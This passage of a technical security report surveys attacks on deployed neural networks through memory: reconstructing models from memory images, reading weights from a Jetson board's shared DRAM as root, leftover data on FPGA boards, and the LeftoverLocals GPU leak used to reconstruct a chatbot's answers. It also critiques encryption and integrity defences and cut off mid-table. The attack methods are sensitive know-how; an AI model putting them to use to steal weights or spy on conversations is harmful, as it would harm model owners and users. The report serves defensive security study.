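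The evidence that the rebuilt models were correct is stronger for some types of model than for others. All 15 vision models had the same scores as before. For the three small language models based on nanoGPT, the error on test text differed by up to 0.02, for example 3.14 instead of 3.16. The researchers attribute this to having resumed the models' training. They lacked the original test data for the three Llama models, so they judged by hand whether the output for 100 text samples made sense. They report 100 percent success, but a slightly damaged model could probably also pass this test.

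A developer who suspects that a competitor has broken the licence of an open model could use ZEN to look for copied code. The researchers tested this by treating YOLOv10, a legitimate extension of YOLOv8, as the suspect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two models' code had a similarity of 0.92, but their layers and tensors scored only 0.34, so the structure of the network alone would have been weak evidence.

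### Models compiled into a program

AiP and ZEN depend on Python, which keeps the names and types of its objects in memory. Small devices such as smart cameras usually run a model as compiled machine code, without these records. *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of building these programs. In one, a compiler turns each layer into its own function and builds the layer's dimensions into the instructions. In the other, a general-purpose program reads a description of the network from a file, often in the manufacturer's own secret format.

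Earlier tools reconstructed the network from machine code by looking for patterns typical of particular compilers. They could handle only programs with a separate function for each layer, and a new compiler or compiler version could require new rules or retraining. *NeuroDeX* (2025), which presents another such tool, adds that compiler optimisations and compressed weights cause further difficulties.

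NeuroScope identifies each step of a running program from the numbers that enter and leave it, rather than from patterns in the machine code. A step that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged, for example, is probably a ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks. Most steps are harder to recognise, partly because the shape of the data is unknown. Eight numbers could form a 2 × 2 × 2 array or a 4 × 2 matrix. Wu, Zou and colleagues trained machine-learning models on artificial examples to infer each step's type and settings. With these models, they recovered the architectures of five small networks on three devices.

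NeuroScope can't observe the individual steps inside an NPU, which carries out several at once and returns only the final result. The researchers therefore made the programs run on the CPU, which works only if a program includes a CPU version of those steps. They also needed the program to be running, because a single memory image doesn't show which numbers went into a step and which came out.

### Getting the images

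AiP and ZEN both start with an existing memory image, and obtaining that image may be the hardest part for an attacker. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues ran the models on their own computer. They used a forensic tool to copy all of its main memory 10 to 120 seconds after testing each model, then immediately copied the program's GPU memory with a debugging function that stops the program. An attacker would need control of the kernel or physical access to the machine to copy all of main memory. If the model ran only on the CPU, the image of main memory would be enough.

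The images also have to be complete and consistent. A running computer changes its memory while the tool copies it, so a pointer copied early may lead to data that has since moved. ZEN checks for this problem, known as smearing, and rejects damaged functions. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the image, that the framework is a common one and that its collection contains the original model.

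Developers can make the analysis harder, but simple methods achieve little. Renaming the layers, for instance, leaves in place the shapes and addresses that the framework needs. Oygenblik and colleagues list a profile of the target's operating system among AiP's requirements, so an unfamiliar system would take extra work to analyse. They concede that a developer could defeat AiP by redesigning the framework and the GPU software, but consider this too much effort for most developers.

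As with the phone apps, encrypting the model file doesn't stop either tool. Hardware that encrypts memory could make the image useless, and ZEN's researchers assume that the target lacks such hardware. A trusted execution environment can prevent the memory from being copied. AiP can't bypass that protection, but its developers expect the tool to work if someone copies the environment's memory by other means.

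## A Jetson board: weights in shared memory read by root, and encryption as the answer

The Jetson AGX Xavier is a small Nvidia computer for robots, drones and other machines that run neural networks locally. Its CPU, GPU and neural accelerators share one set of DRAM chips, as on a phone, so it has no separate graphics memory like the one AiP had to copy. In an April 2026 preprint, Naskar showed that a program with root privileges can read the weights directly from this shared memory.

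### The extraction

Naskar loaded three models with PyTorch: ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, which recognise images, and DistilBERT-Tiny, which processes text. Because the GPU uses its own virtual addresses, the attacking program first used the board's normal graphics driver to find the physical DRAM addresses that held the weights. It then had the kernel map those addresses into the program's address space, where it could read the weights like its own data.

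For all three models, every byte matched PyTorch's copy of the weights. The program needed root but didn't exploit any flaw in the kernel.

Naskar calls this a trivial attack for anyone with such privileges. Reading the weights was simple, but the experiment skipped the step that took the most work in AiP, which was finding them in memory. The person who loads a model knows which tensors to ask for, whereas someone attacking another person's program must first find them. The paper doesn't describe such a search. The models were also small (ResNet-18 takes up 46.8 MB), although the method doesn't depend on size.

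### Root and the kernel's memory filter

The root process could read the weights despite process isolation because the kernel added the necessary page-table entries at its request. Isolation still held for programs without root, which couldn't have made that request.

Linux has a standard filter for this kind of request, and whoever builds the kernel can switch it on. With the filter on, root can still reach the control registers of devices, which some programs need, but not ordinary DRAM. Without it, according to its help text, root can access all memory, including the kernel's. Cook (2017), a Linux developer, proposed making the filter the default on x86 processors and on 64-bit Arm processors, which Jetsons use, and said that kernels had been shipping with it for years.

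Naskar doesn't report how the board's kernel was configured. Since the read succeeded, the filter was probably off, and switching it on would probably have made the second step fail. The result therefore depends on the kernel's configuration as well as the shared DRAM.

The filter alone wouldn't stop a root user, who can normally load a kernel module that runs with the kernel's privileges and can read any page of memory. Linux's lockdown mode closes the physical-memory interface and refuses unsigned modules. But someone who owns the board may be able to install a different kernel, unless the board checks the kernel's signature at boot. A company that sells a robot with a valuable model inside would need all of these measures, and none of them protects against someone who probes the DRAM chips.

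### Data left by finished programs

Weights can also stay in DRAM after the program that loaded them ends. Two studies examined what programs leave in DRAM on boards from Xilinx, now part of AMD. These boards combine Arm processor cores with an FPGA, an area of the chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, for example into a neural accelerator.

Madabhushi, Kundu and Holcomb (2024), in *Memory Scraping Attack on Xilinx FPGAs*, ran the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on a ZCU104 board. While it ran, an attacking program recorded the physical addresses of ResNet-50's heap. After ResNet-50 finished, the attacker read those addresses and found the old data still there, because the board's version of Linux hadn't cleared them. The researchers confirmed the result on a second board, the ZCU102.

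The attacker relied on a Xilinx debugging tool that shows where other users' programs are in physical memory, information that an ordinary Linux system hides. Madabhushi and colleagues describe the attacker as another user of the board, but the command prompts in their paper are the kind Linux normally shows to root, so it is unclear whether a user without root could do the same.

The leftover data contained the model's name and the input image, whose pixels the researchers had overwritten with a single value to make it easy to spot. The image was at the same distance from the start of the heap in every run. An attacker could therefore find that distance by running the same model with a test image, then use it to recover someone else's image. The paper's list of contributions also mentions weights, but its results don't include any. The heap was about 23 MB, slightly too small for ResNet-50's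 roughly 25 million weights even at one byte each.

The other study, *Resurrection Attack* (Madabhushi, Mummidi and colleagues, 2024), tested whether hardware access checks solve the problem. The ZCU102 has memory protection units, which reserve regions of memory for particular users. In the test, a program on one of the board's processors wrote test words to a protected region while an attacker on another processor tried to read them. The protection unit blocked the attacker while the first program ran. After that program ended, the attacker could read the words, both when the researchers switched the protection off and when they reassigned the region to the attacker. The unit controls who may read a region but doesn't erase it when the owner changes.

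Neither study recovered any weights, but they show that an attacker may still be able to read data from memory after inference ends, and that access checks don't shorten the time available for this unless something also overwrites the memory. If the weights were encrypted in DRAM, any left there would be useless without the key. A leftover input image would be protected in the same way only if the design also encrypted inputs, and Naskar's design encrypts only weights.

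### Decrypting between DRAM and the NPU

Naskar's design, Tessera, keeps the weights encrypted in DRAM even during inference. An additional circuit between the memory controller and the NPU decrypts them as the NPU fetches them. No one has built a chip with this circuit, although some of the measurements behind the design come from real hardware.

The key has to reach the circuit without passing through the operating system. Each chip would contain a private key that only a secure enclave, a separate security processor on the same chip, can use. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key, then encrypts that key for one particular chip, together with a fingerprint of the app that may use the model. When the app starts, the operating system passes this package to the enclave but can't decrypt it. The enclave checks the app's signature and sends the key to the circuit over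 a connection that the CPU can't read.

The circuit uses the AES cipher in counter mode. AES turns 16 bytes into 16 other bytes under a key $k$. In counter mode its input is a number, the counter, instead of the data. An XOR operation then combines the output, or keystream, with the data, flipping every data bit for which the keystream has a 1. With plaintext $P$ and ciphertext $C$, encryption and decryption are the same operation:

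$$C = P \oplus \mathrm{AES}_k(\mathrm{ctr}), \qquad P = C \oplus \mathrm{AES}_k(\mathrm{ctr})$$

Because the keystream doesn't depend on the data, the circuit can compute it while the data are still on their way from DRAM. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) cites this overlap as one reason protected accelerators commonly use counter mode. Counter mode requires that no counter value ever repeat under the same key.

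Tessera derives the counter from the physical address $P_{\mathrm{addr}}$ of each 64-byte line:

$$\mathrm{CTR}(P_{\mathrm{addr}}) = IV_{\mathrm{base}} \,\|\, \left\lfloor \frac{P_{\mathrm{addr}}}{64} \right\rfloor$$

Here $IV_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a 96-bit number that belongs to the model, and $\|$ means that the second number follows the first. The line number has 32 bits, enough for 256 GiB of memory. The circuit handles each line as follows:

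1. The NPU requests a line, and the circuit reads the physical address from the request.
2. The circuit calculates the counter and starts AES. Meanwhile, the DRAM looks up the encrypted line.
3. The line arrives, and the circuit combines it with the finished keystream, which takes one or two clock cycles.
4. The plaintext goes into the NPU's on-chip memory. A rule in the SMMU, which software in the normal world can't change, stops the CPU from reading it there.

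If the weights in DRAM had been encrypted, the root program in the Jetson experiment would have read only ciphertext. An attacker who cooled the DRAM chips or tapped their wires would get the same ciphertext.

Another task on the NPU could still read a tile left in on-chip memory, so a hardware engine overwrites that memory and the circuit deletes its key before the NPU switches tasks. A compromised driver might still alter the protected task's own commands so that the NPU writes weights back to DRAM as if they were results. Naskar restricts the on-chip memory to the NPU's own transfers, which wouldn't prevent this attack, and doesn't discuss it.

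### Four counters per line

The counter formula has an error that would leak weights if someone built the circuit exactly as written. It gives one counter for each 64-byte line, but AES produces only 16 bytes per counter. The circuit needs four different counters for each line, and the paper doesn't define them.

Suppose the circuit simply used the same 16 bytes of keystream four times. Take a weight byte of 102 in one quarter of the line and a zero at the same place in another quarter, both encrypted with the keystream byte 57:

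$$102 \oplus 57 = 95, \qquad 0 \oplus 57 = 57, \qquad 95 \oplus 57 = 102$$

An attacker who combines the two encrypted bytes recovers the weight without knowing the key. This works wherever one of the two bytes was zero before encryption, and many compressed networks contain long runs of zeros. Naskar uses the same argument to prove that a fixed counter is unsafe and that counters must vary with the address. Tessera's counters vary from line to line, but the proof also applies within a line.

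Counting upwards from the given value, as counter-mode software normally does, isn't safe either. Line 100 would use counters 100 to 103 and line 101 would use 101 to 104, so the second quarter of one line would share its keystream with the first quarter of the next.

A simple fix is to divide the address by 16 instead of 64, which gives every 16-byte block its own counter. 32 bits then cover 64 GiB, which is still plenty for a small board. The circuit wouldn't need to be larger, because Naskar's estimate of its size already allows for one AES operation per 16 bytes. Commercial designs also divide the line this way. For example, memory encryption in Intel's processors covers each 64-byte line with four separate AES blocks (Intel, 2026).

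### Physical addresses and a file encrypted in advance

A more difficult problem is that the developer encrypts the weights before anyone knows which physical addresses they will occupy. The operating system chooses the addresses when it loads the model. They differ between devices and between starts, and the pages are usually scattered. If the counters used for encryption don't match those addresses, the circuit produces nonsense. The paper doesn't explain how they come to match.

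The enclave could decrypt the file when loading it and re-encrypt it for its actual addresses. Wang and colleagues' decryption test suggests that this need not take long, though a small security processor could be slower. Re-encryption would also require a fresh $IV_{\mathrm{base}}$ for every load. Tessera's $IV_{\mathrm{base}}$ stays the same for the life of the model, so if two loads placed different weights at the same address, both would get the same keystream. An attacker who had copied the DRAM after each load could cancel out the keystream, as in the example above. *SeDA* (2025), another design for protected accelerators, avoids such repeats by adding to the address a version number that increases with each write.

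Counters could also come from a weight's position in the file, which the developer does know. The circuit would then need a table showing which part of the file each physical page holds, and the kernel must not be able to change it. Otherwise a compromised kernel could present one part of the model as another. Tessera prevents this attack by tying the counter to the physical address. Reserving a fixed region of DRAM for the model would also work, but Tessera is partly meant to avoid such reservations. Naskar gives the example of an 8 GB phone that would lose 2 GB to one.

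### Measured latencies, calculated throughput

Tessera adds almost no delay if the keystream is ready before the encrypted line arrives:

$$T_{\mathrm{keystream}} < T_{\mathrm{DRAM}}$$

Naskar measured both times on three platforms, with AES software running on the CPU in place of the missing circuit. The remaining figures in the table are calculations:

| | Intel i9-12900H | Jetson AGX Xavier | Jetson AGX Orin | Basis |
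|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystream for 64 bytes | 4.2 ns | 16.8 ns | 12.1 ns | Measured, in software |
| One DRAM access | 71.6 ns | 43.2 ns | 38.7 ns | Measured |
| Bandwidth if AES starts after the data arrive | 94.4% | 72.0% | 76.2% | Calculated from the measurements |
| Bandwidth with Tessera | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | Calculated |
| Clearing on-chip memory | 5.4 µs | 9.8 µs | 5.7 µs | Calculated |

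The measurements satisfy the condition on every platform with at least 26 nanoseconds to spare. But each measurement covers a single line, and an NPU requests a continuous stream. At 22.4 GB/s, which Naskar takes as the limit of the Intel computer's memory, a new line arrives every 2.9 nanoseconds. The software needs 4.2 nanoseconds to produce a keystream, so it would manage only about 15 GB/s if it handled one line at a time. A real circuit would have to work on several blocks at once, as Naskar's size estimate assumes. *SeDA* runs several AES engines in parallel to keep up with the memory.

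The headline result, 98.4 percent of peak bandwidth, comes from assuming that the final XOR adds two cycles to every 128-cycle transfer. This gives 128/130, or 98.46 percent, which is rounded down in the abstract and up in the table. The figure is the same for all three platforms because the calculation doesn't use the measured latencies. Naskar acknowledges that the model leaves out effects such as competition for the DRAM and describes the results as upper bounds. The peak used in the comparison is also the 22.4 GB/s, whereas a single memory module of the type named in the paper has a theoretical peak of 38.4 GB/s.

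The cost of clearing on-chip memory is the time to overwrite it plus about 1.5 microseconds for saving the task's state and switching worlds. For 2 MB at 512 GB/s:

$$\frac{2\ \text{MB}}{512\ \text{GB/s}} + 1.5\ \mu\text{s} \approx 3.9\ \mu\text{s} + 1.5\ \mu\text{s} = 5.4\ \mu\text{s}$$

This is short compared with the 100 microseconds or more that Naskar gives for an operating system's task switch. However, the 2 MB is the cache of the Intel chip's built-in graphics unit, not the memory of an NPU. The formula also leaves out the time the interrupted task needs to fetch its tile again. Refilling all 2 MB at 22.4 GB/s would take about 89 microseconds, much longer than clearing it.

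### What pages do in AMD's and Intel's memory encryption

AMD and Intel already sell processors that encrypt DRAM. Naskar argues that this encryption is badly suited to NPUs because it works on whole pages of 4,096 bytes, but the manufacturers' documents contradict this. In Naskar's account, an NPU that wants a tile of 128 bytes would have to fetch the entire page, 32 times as much data as it needs, and for a tile of 288 bytes the factor would be 15.

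Kaplan, Powell and Woller (2021), in *AMD MEMORY ENCRYPTION*, describe an AES engine in the memory controller that encrypts data on each write to DRAM and decrypts it on each read. A bit in the page tables marks which pages to encrypt, but the system can decrypt part of a page without fetching the whole page. Devices can also access encrypted memory by DMA. They expect encryption to have very little effect on overall performance, although this is AMD's own estimate and the document has no measurements.

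Intel's engine likewise sits directly in the path to memory. In the version with several keys, the page tables select the key for each page, but the encryption works on 16-byte blocks within a line. The 32-fold penalty would apply to a system that decrypted a page at a time, which neither of these does. Naskar's 4.5 GB/s ceiling for page-level encryption and claimed saving of more than 22 millijoules per inference with Tessera fail for the same reason, because both assume an average five-fold penalty.

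The more important difference is who receives the plaintext. AMD's and Intel's basic memory encryption decrypts data for any software that the page tables allow to read it. Intel states in its white paper that the technology doesn't protect against malware running in the operating system. Intel adds that in the version with several keys, all processor cores and DMA engines have access to the same set of keys. Either company's basic encryption would have protected the Jetson's weights from someone who removed the DRAM chips, but the root program would still have received plaintext. Tessera would decrypt weights only for the NPU, and this advantage doesn't depend on the claim about pages. AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX do shut out privileged software, but only from virtual machines on the CPU. Some data-centre GPUs have a comparable mode.

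### Integrity without a hash tree

Tessera hides the weights but can't detect changes to them. In counter mode, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. An attacker who can write to DRAM could therefore damage the model, or make it misclassify particular inputs, without knowing the key. Naskar calls this the most urgent gap to close before using the design in a product.

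The usual remedy is a message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that only someone with the right key can compute. The hardware stores one with each block and checks it on every read. This catches altered data, but not a replay, in which the attacker puts back an old block with its old, valid MAC. Conventional designs detect replays by keeping a counter for each block and protecting the counters with a tree of further checks, whose root never leaves the chip. Naskar suggests such a tree for a future version of Tessera. Each read may then require several more reads to check the tree.

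Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *TNPU*, take advantage of the way neural networks use memory. An NPU reads and writes whole tensors or tiles in an order that the software knows in advance, so one version number per tensor or tile is enough. The scheme works like this:

1. When the NPU writes a tile to DRAM, trusted software on the CPU increases the tile's version number.
2. For each 64-byte block, the hardware computes an 8-byte MAC from the contents, the address and the version number, and stores it in DRAM.
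3. When the NPU reads the tile back, the software supplies the version number it expects.
4. The hardware computes the MAC again. If an attacker has put back an old block, the version numbers differ, the MACs don't match and the read fails.

The version numbers averaged 1.3 KB and never exceeded 7.5 KB in the 14 networks the researchers tested. The software keeps them in a small region of memory that still has a conventional tree, while the much larger region with weights and intermediate results doesn't need one. TNPU also encrypts the larger region, using the same AES mode as Intel. To keep the operating system out, the hardware checks a protected table of page owners before it accepts a new address translation from the CPU or the NPU.

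Lee and colleagues measured the slowdown in a simulator. On a small NPU, the networks took 9.0 percent longer with TNPU than without protection, and on a larger one they took 8.6 percent longer. With a conventional tree, they took 21.1 and 17.3 percent longer. Most of TNPU's remaining slowdown comes from the extra traffic for the MACs, which add 8 bytes to every 64.

In *Seculator*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2022) simulated TNPU alongside their own design, which checks integrity once per layer. They found TNPU 22 percent slower than an unprotected NPU, a larger slowdown than Lee and colleagues reported. They used different networks and gave the NPU half as much on-chip memory as the smaller of Lee and colleagues' two configurations. The slowdown from integrity protection evidently varies a good deal with the network and the hardware, and neither team had a real chip to measure it on.

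Tessera could probably detect tampering with an even simpler scheme than TNPU's. Weights don't change during inference, so an attacker has no older version to put back unless the same addresses held something else under the same key. A MAC that covers the address and a number unique to each load would detect both changes and replays, without a tree or version numbers for individual tensors. The MACs would still have to be transferred with the weights. At 8 bytes for every 64 bytes of weights, they would reduce Tessera's calculated share of bandwidth from 98.4 to about 87 percent.

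Intel avoids that traffic on some of its chips by storing a shorter integrity code in the part of memory meant for error correction. This method leaves less room for correcting errors and doesn't detect replays by someone with physical access to the memory. It would work on a small board only if the board's DRAM has such spare bits.

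## LeftoverLocals: reading what another program left in GPU local memory

The attacking program on the Jetson board needed root, but a flaw called LeftoverLocals let ordinary programs read other programs' data. Some GPUs did not clear their local memory between programs, so the next program could read what was left there. Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed the flaw on 16 January 2024.

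A GPU consists of many compute units, each with its own arithmetic units and a small local memory. An application gives the GPU a series of short programs called kernels (unrelated to operating system kernels), for example one for each layer of a neural network. GPUs generally finish one kernel before starting the next, even if the two belong to different users. On the affected GPUs, data stayed in local memory after the kernel that wrote them had finished, although no specification guarantees this.

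To exploit this, an attacker must run a program on the same machine while the victim is using the GPU. The program needs only permission to run computations on the GPU, which ordinary applications usually have. The code that reads the leftover data can be shorter than ten lines. Page tables do not protect local memory or any other scratchpad. The victim is unlikely to notice the reads because the GPU neither checks nor logs them.

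### The writer and the listener

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested GPUs with two programs, a writer and a listener, which took turns:

1. The writer fills all of the local memory with a known number, such as 123, and ends.
2. The listener starts. It reads the local memory without having written anything there, and copies the contents to the GPU's large memory.
3. An ordinary program on the CPU fetches the copy and looks for the number 123.

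If the listener reliably finds the number, the GPU is leaking data. On a server, the writer and the listener can belong to different users or run in separate containers, which are meant to keep applications apart. On a phone, they can be different apps.

The listener found the writer's number on eight devices: three from Apple, three with AMD graphics and two phones with Qualcomm chips. On three devices with Arm GPUs, it found data but not the writer's number, and Arm concluded that the data came from the listener's own process. It found only zeros on three other devices, one each with Nvidia, Intel and Imagination graphics. These add up to 14 devices, but the text of Sorensen and Khlaaf's paper gives a total of 11.

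A clean result on one device doesn't clear its manufacturer. Google later found the leak on other Imagination GPUs.

The attack was harder on phones because the researchers couldn't run the listener in the background while another app was using the GPU. They had to show both apps side by side or switch quickly between them. Web pages got only zeros, even on vulnerable devices, because browsers initialise local memory before a page's GPU program can read it. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought cloud companies were unlikely to let customers share a GPU in a vulnerable way, but they couldn't confirm this. They did observe the leak on Linux servers with several users.

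### Reconstructing a chatbot's answers

To show what an attacker could do with the leak, the researchers spied on a chat with a language model. The victim ran WizardLM-7B on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT graphics card using llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. WizardLM-7B is publicly available and has 7 billion weights, which were compressed to 5 bits each for this demonstration.

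In the first of the attack's two stages, the attacker finds out which model the victim is running. The program that multiplies a layer's matrices keeps tiles of weights and tiles of inputs in local memory. It leaves behind about 2.5 MB of each for each layer, or about 80 MB of weights over the model's 33 layers. The attacker compares these weights with public models and downloads the one that matches. Sorensen and Khlaaf assume that this comparison is easy and don't describe carrying it out.

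In the second stage, the attacker waits for the model's last layer, which determines the next token of the answer. This layer multiplies a vector $h$, the result of all the earlier layers, by a matrix of weights:

$$z = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,h$$

The result $z$ contains a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and llama.cpp uses these scores to choose the next token. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is 128 MB, which the researchers judged too large to steal in full. The vector $h$ is only about 4 KB and fits easily in the local memory of a single compute unit. The attacker reads $h$ there, takes $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ from the downloaded copy of the model and repeats the multiplication. By doing this for every token, the attacker can follow the conversation as the model generates its answers.

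The attacker has to recognise $h$ among the other leftover data. In the researchers' tests, it was nearly always the only 4 KB block of floating-point numbers with zeros on both sides. They expect other models and GPUs to need a different rule.

The reconstructed text had mistakes. Some tokens appeared twice because the listener ran twice before the model had computed the next one, and others were missing because the listener ran too late. Occasionally the attacker mistook other data for $h$ and got a nonsense token. Other tokens were wrong but close in meaning to the right one, such as "Facebook" in place of another company's name. The researchers attribute these substitutions to errors in the copy of $h$. Another possible cause is that chat programs often choose at random among the tokens with high scores, and the attacker can't see that choice. Sorensen and Khlaaf describe the fidelity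 as high but give no error rate.

The researchers also changed the victim's software. The version of llama.cpp they used stored partial results in local memory during this kind of multiplication, rather than all of $h$. They replaced that routine with their own, which they considered closer to normal practice on GPUs. They believe the original could also be attacked using more complicated mathematics, but they didn't demonstrate this.

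### What came out of the model

The experiment therefore recovered the text of the answers, with some errors, from the input of the last layer. It could also have read up to 80 MB of weights per query, which is less than 2 percent of the model's size of about 4.4 GB at 5 bits per weight.

The LeftoverLocals paper says the attacker can obtain the full model only by downloading the public copy, so any report that the attack was shown to yield a complete model is wrong. The often-quoted figure of 181 MB per query can also mislead. It matches 33 layers at 5.5 MB each, so it includes the inputs as well as the weights, and it was probably calculated from the size of the local memory.

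Some coverage also confused local memory with VRAM, the separate DRAM that serves as the card's main memory. Tom's Hardware's *Graphics card flaw enables data theft in AMD, Apple, and Qualcomm chips* reported that AMD's planned fix would clear the VRAM, but AMD's statement, quoted in ITPro's *GPU memory vulnerability could allow hackers to access LLM responses*, was about local memory. The difference is large because a card's DRAM usually holds every weight of the model it is running.

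The Radeon card has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each:

$$84 \times 64\ \text{KB} = 5{,}376\ \text{KB} \approx 5.5\ \text{MB}$$

A model with 7 billion weights at 4 bits, or half a byte, takes up 3.5 GB:

$$\frac{7 \times 10^9 \times 0.5\ \text{bytes}}{5.5 \times 10^6\ \text{bytes}} \approx 636$$

The model is over 600 times as large as all the local memory on the card, or almost 800 times at the 5 bits per weight of the tested version. The next table makes the same comparison for the Snapdragon NPU described earlier and for two older Nvidia cards, which Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani tested for similar leaks in *CUDA Leaks* (2013).

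| Chip | On-chip memory filled by programs | Size of a 3.5 GB model relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GeForce GT 640 | 2 × 16 KB = 32 KB | about 107,000 times |
| Nvidia Tesla C2050 | 14 × 48 KB = 672 KB | about 5,100 times |
| AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT | 84 × 64 KB = 5.5 MB | about 640 times |
| NPU of the Snapdragon 8 Elite | 8 MB | about 420 times |

Phone GPUs have less local memory. Qualcomm's Adreno 740 has eight compute units, so even at 64 KB each it would have only 512 KB. Newer desktop cards have somewhat more per unit. *Theodosian* (2025), a paper on computing with encrypted data, gives 100 KB for each unit of Nvidia's RTX 5090.

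### Why repeated reads don't add up to the model

The size of the model wouldn't protect it if every read produced new weights. At 2.5 MB per read, 1,750 reads would cover all 4.4 GB. With one read for each of the 33 layers in every query, that would take only 53 queries.

The main obstacle is that the GPU program overwrites earlier tiles with later ones. The listener normally runs only after the program has ended, so it gets just the last tiles, as in the 16-tile example at the start of this report. At the next query, the program probably goes through the same matrix in much the same order and leaves many of the same tiles, so the attacker collects roughly the same 80 MB again.

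The repetition may not be exact, because the GPU may distribute the work differently from one run to the next, and a longer prompt may change how the program divides up the matrix. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, adds that an attacker can read data from a GPU program that is still running, which would expose some tiles from the middle of the matrix too. Sorensen and Khlaaf don't report how many different weights an attacker would collect over many queries, so 80 MB isn't a proven limit.

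The attacker would also have to put the tiles in order, because local memory holds no record of a tile's layer or its position in the matrix. For a public model, the attacker can search a downloaded copy for the same numbers, but there is no such copy of a secret model. AiP used the framework's records to assemble models, but those are in main memory, where the listener can't read them.

About half of the leftover data consists of activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, which can look just like weights. Activations change with the victim's input while weights stay the same, so an attacker with many reads could probably separate the two, but this wouldn't recover the missing tiles.

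Some layers may leave no weights in local memory. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector uses each weight only once but the vector many times, so a fast program often keeps just the vector there. The last layer in the experiment worked this way. A language model that writes one token at a time for one user mostly multiplies matrices by single vectors, so its weights would appear in local memory mainly while it processes the prompt.

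LeftoverLocals therefore threatens the privacy of conversations more than the secrecy of weights. The demonstrated attack requires public weights, because with a secret model the attacker could still read $h$ but would lack the matrix needed to turn it into text.

### Earlier leaks on Nvidia cards

Researchers had found the same kind of leak on Nvidia GPUs more than ten years earlier. In Di Pietro and colleagues' test, one process repeatedly copied a series of consecutive numbers into local memory, and another process read that memory. The second process recovered all the numbers, and they were in the right order because the card assigned work to its units in a fixed sequence.

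This worked only while the first process was running, because Nvidia's software cleared the local memory before the process exited. Clearing the memory at exit would do little to protect a language model on a server, because its process may run for weeks.

The researchers found a leak in the cards' DRAM as well. After a process had ended, another process could request the same amount of memory and receive the old contents in full. They tried this on a program that encrypted data on the GPU and obtained the key or the unencrypted text in about 30 percent of attempts on the GeForce card and 12 percent on the Tesla. On the GeForce, they could also read parts of another process's memory while it was still in use by requesting more registers than the chip had.

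According to *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018), resetting a GPU didn't remove leftover data, and only a hard reboot did.

Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that this earlier research is why they found no leak on a newer Nvidia card. AMD has since had to fix a leak of the more serious kind. *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* describes a flaw in AMD's Linux drivers that let a malicious process read data left in global memory, the large memory available to all compute units. On a graphics card, this is the DRAM that holds the model. A leak from global memory isn't limited to a few megabytes at a time, as LeftoverLocals is. AMD lists the flaw as fixed from version 6.10 of the Linux kernel.

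### Clearing the memory

The remedy for LeftoverLocals is to overwrite local memory before another user's program can read it. The GPU program can do this by writing zeros as its last step. But the compiler, which translates the program for the GPU, may remove that step because nothing uses the zeros afterwards. The code that uses local memory is also often deep inside a library, where the developer of a chat application is unlikely to find or change it.

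It is more practical for the driver or the GPU's firmware to clear the memory for every program. A driver from Mesa, an open-source graphics project, already cleared the local memory of AMD cards, but it used a separate GPU program to do this. An attacker's listener could get into the queue between the victim's program and the clearing program, and read the data before they were gone. To prevent this, the GPU has to treat the computation and the clearing as one step that nothing can interrupt.

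AMD chose to keep processes apart as well. According to *AMDGPU Process Isolation* in the Linux kernel documentation, AMD's Linux driver can make all processes, including those that only draw graphics, take turns on the GPU, and run a program between them that clears local memory and registers. An administrator can also start this program by hand, for example when a user logs out.

Clearing local memory should take very little time. The compute units can each clear their own 64 KB in parallel. A unit that writes 128 bytes per clock cycle would need 512 cycles, or about a quarter of a microsecond at 2 GHz, plus the time to start the clearing program. Nvidia and Intel GPUs appear to clear local memory already, which suggests that the delay is acceptable.

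Making processes take turns is likely to slow the GPU more than clearing its local memory. In its security bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD expects a small slowdown from clearing and a larger one from taking turns, which depends on how many processes would otherwise have run in parallel. It gives no figures. A server that runs one large model on each card would slow down little, because the model has no other processes to wait for, but a card shared by many small jobs could slow down much more.

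### Fixes by manufacturer

Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC in September 2023 and gave manufacturers 125 days to prepare for its disclosure. Not all of them had a fix by then. The table gives each manufacturer's latest published status.

| Manufacturer | Affected? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Optional mode, in drivers released since May 2024; off by default |
| Apple | Yes | Fixes shipped with the A17 and M3 processors; status of many older devices unclear |
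| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware update in January 2024 for some devices |
| Imagination | Some GPUs | Fixed in the driver kit released to customers in December 2023 |
| Nvidia | No, according to the company | No fix needed |
| Arm | No, according to the company | No fix needed |
| Intel | No leak found in the test; CERT/CC lists it as unaffected | No fix needed |

The patch status of older Apple devices is the least clear. When Sorensen and Khlaaf repeated their test on 10 January 2024, an iPad Air with the A12 chip no longer leaked, but a MacBook Air with the M2 still did. Apple's statement to CERT/CC mentions only the M3 and A17. TechRepublic reported that Qualcomm hadn't published a complete list of affected devices. Imagination Technologies changed its drivers and firmware, but device makers still have to pass these updates on to their customers.

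AMD's fix took the longest. The company first announced that the mode would arrive in March 2024, but the Windows driver for the series that includes the RX 7900 XT came out in June 2025. In the July 2025 revision of the bulletin, AMD was still planning Windows drivers for several older series for that October. An administrator also has to switch the mode on, so an AMD card with up-to-date software and default settings may still leak.

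## NPU scratchpads: reading between tasks, and the checks that prevent it

LeftoverLocals affected GPUs, but an NPU's scratchpad can also expose leftover tiles. The risk depends on whether someone else's task can run on the same NPU. In a car, for example, Feng and colleagues expect the network that maps the surroundings to share an NPU with the entertainment system. Sharing is attractive because a single network rarely keeps an NPU busy. Most of the workloads they analysed on one of Google's TPUs used less than half of its computing power.

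The scratchpad matters mainly to an attacker who can't read the whole model from main memory. Such an attacker could be an ordinary app, or someone who controls the kernel on a device that encrypts the weights in DRAM or keeps them in the secure world.

### Five routes to a tile

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
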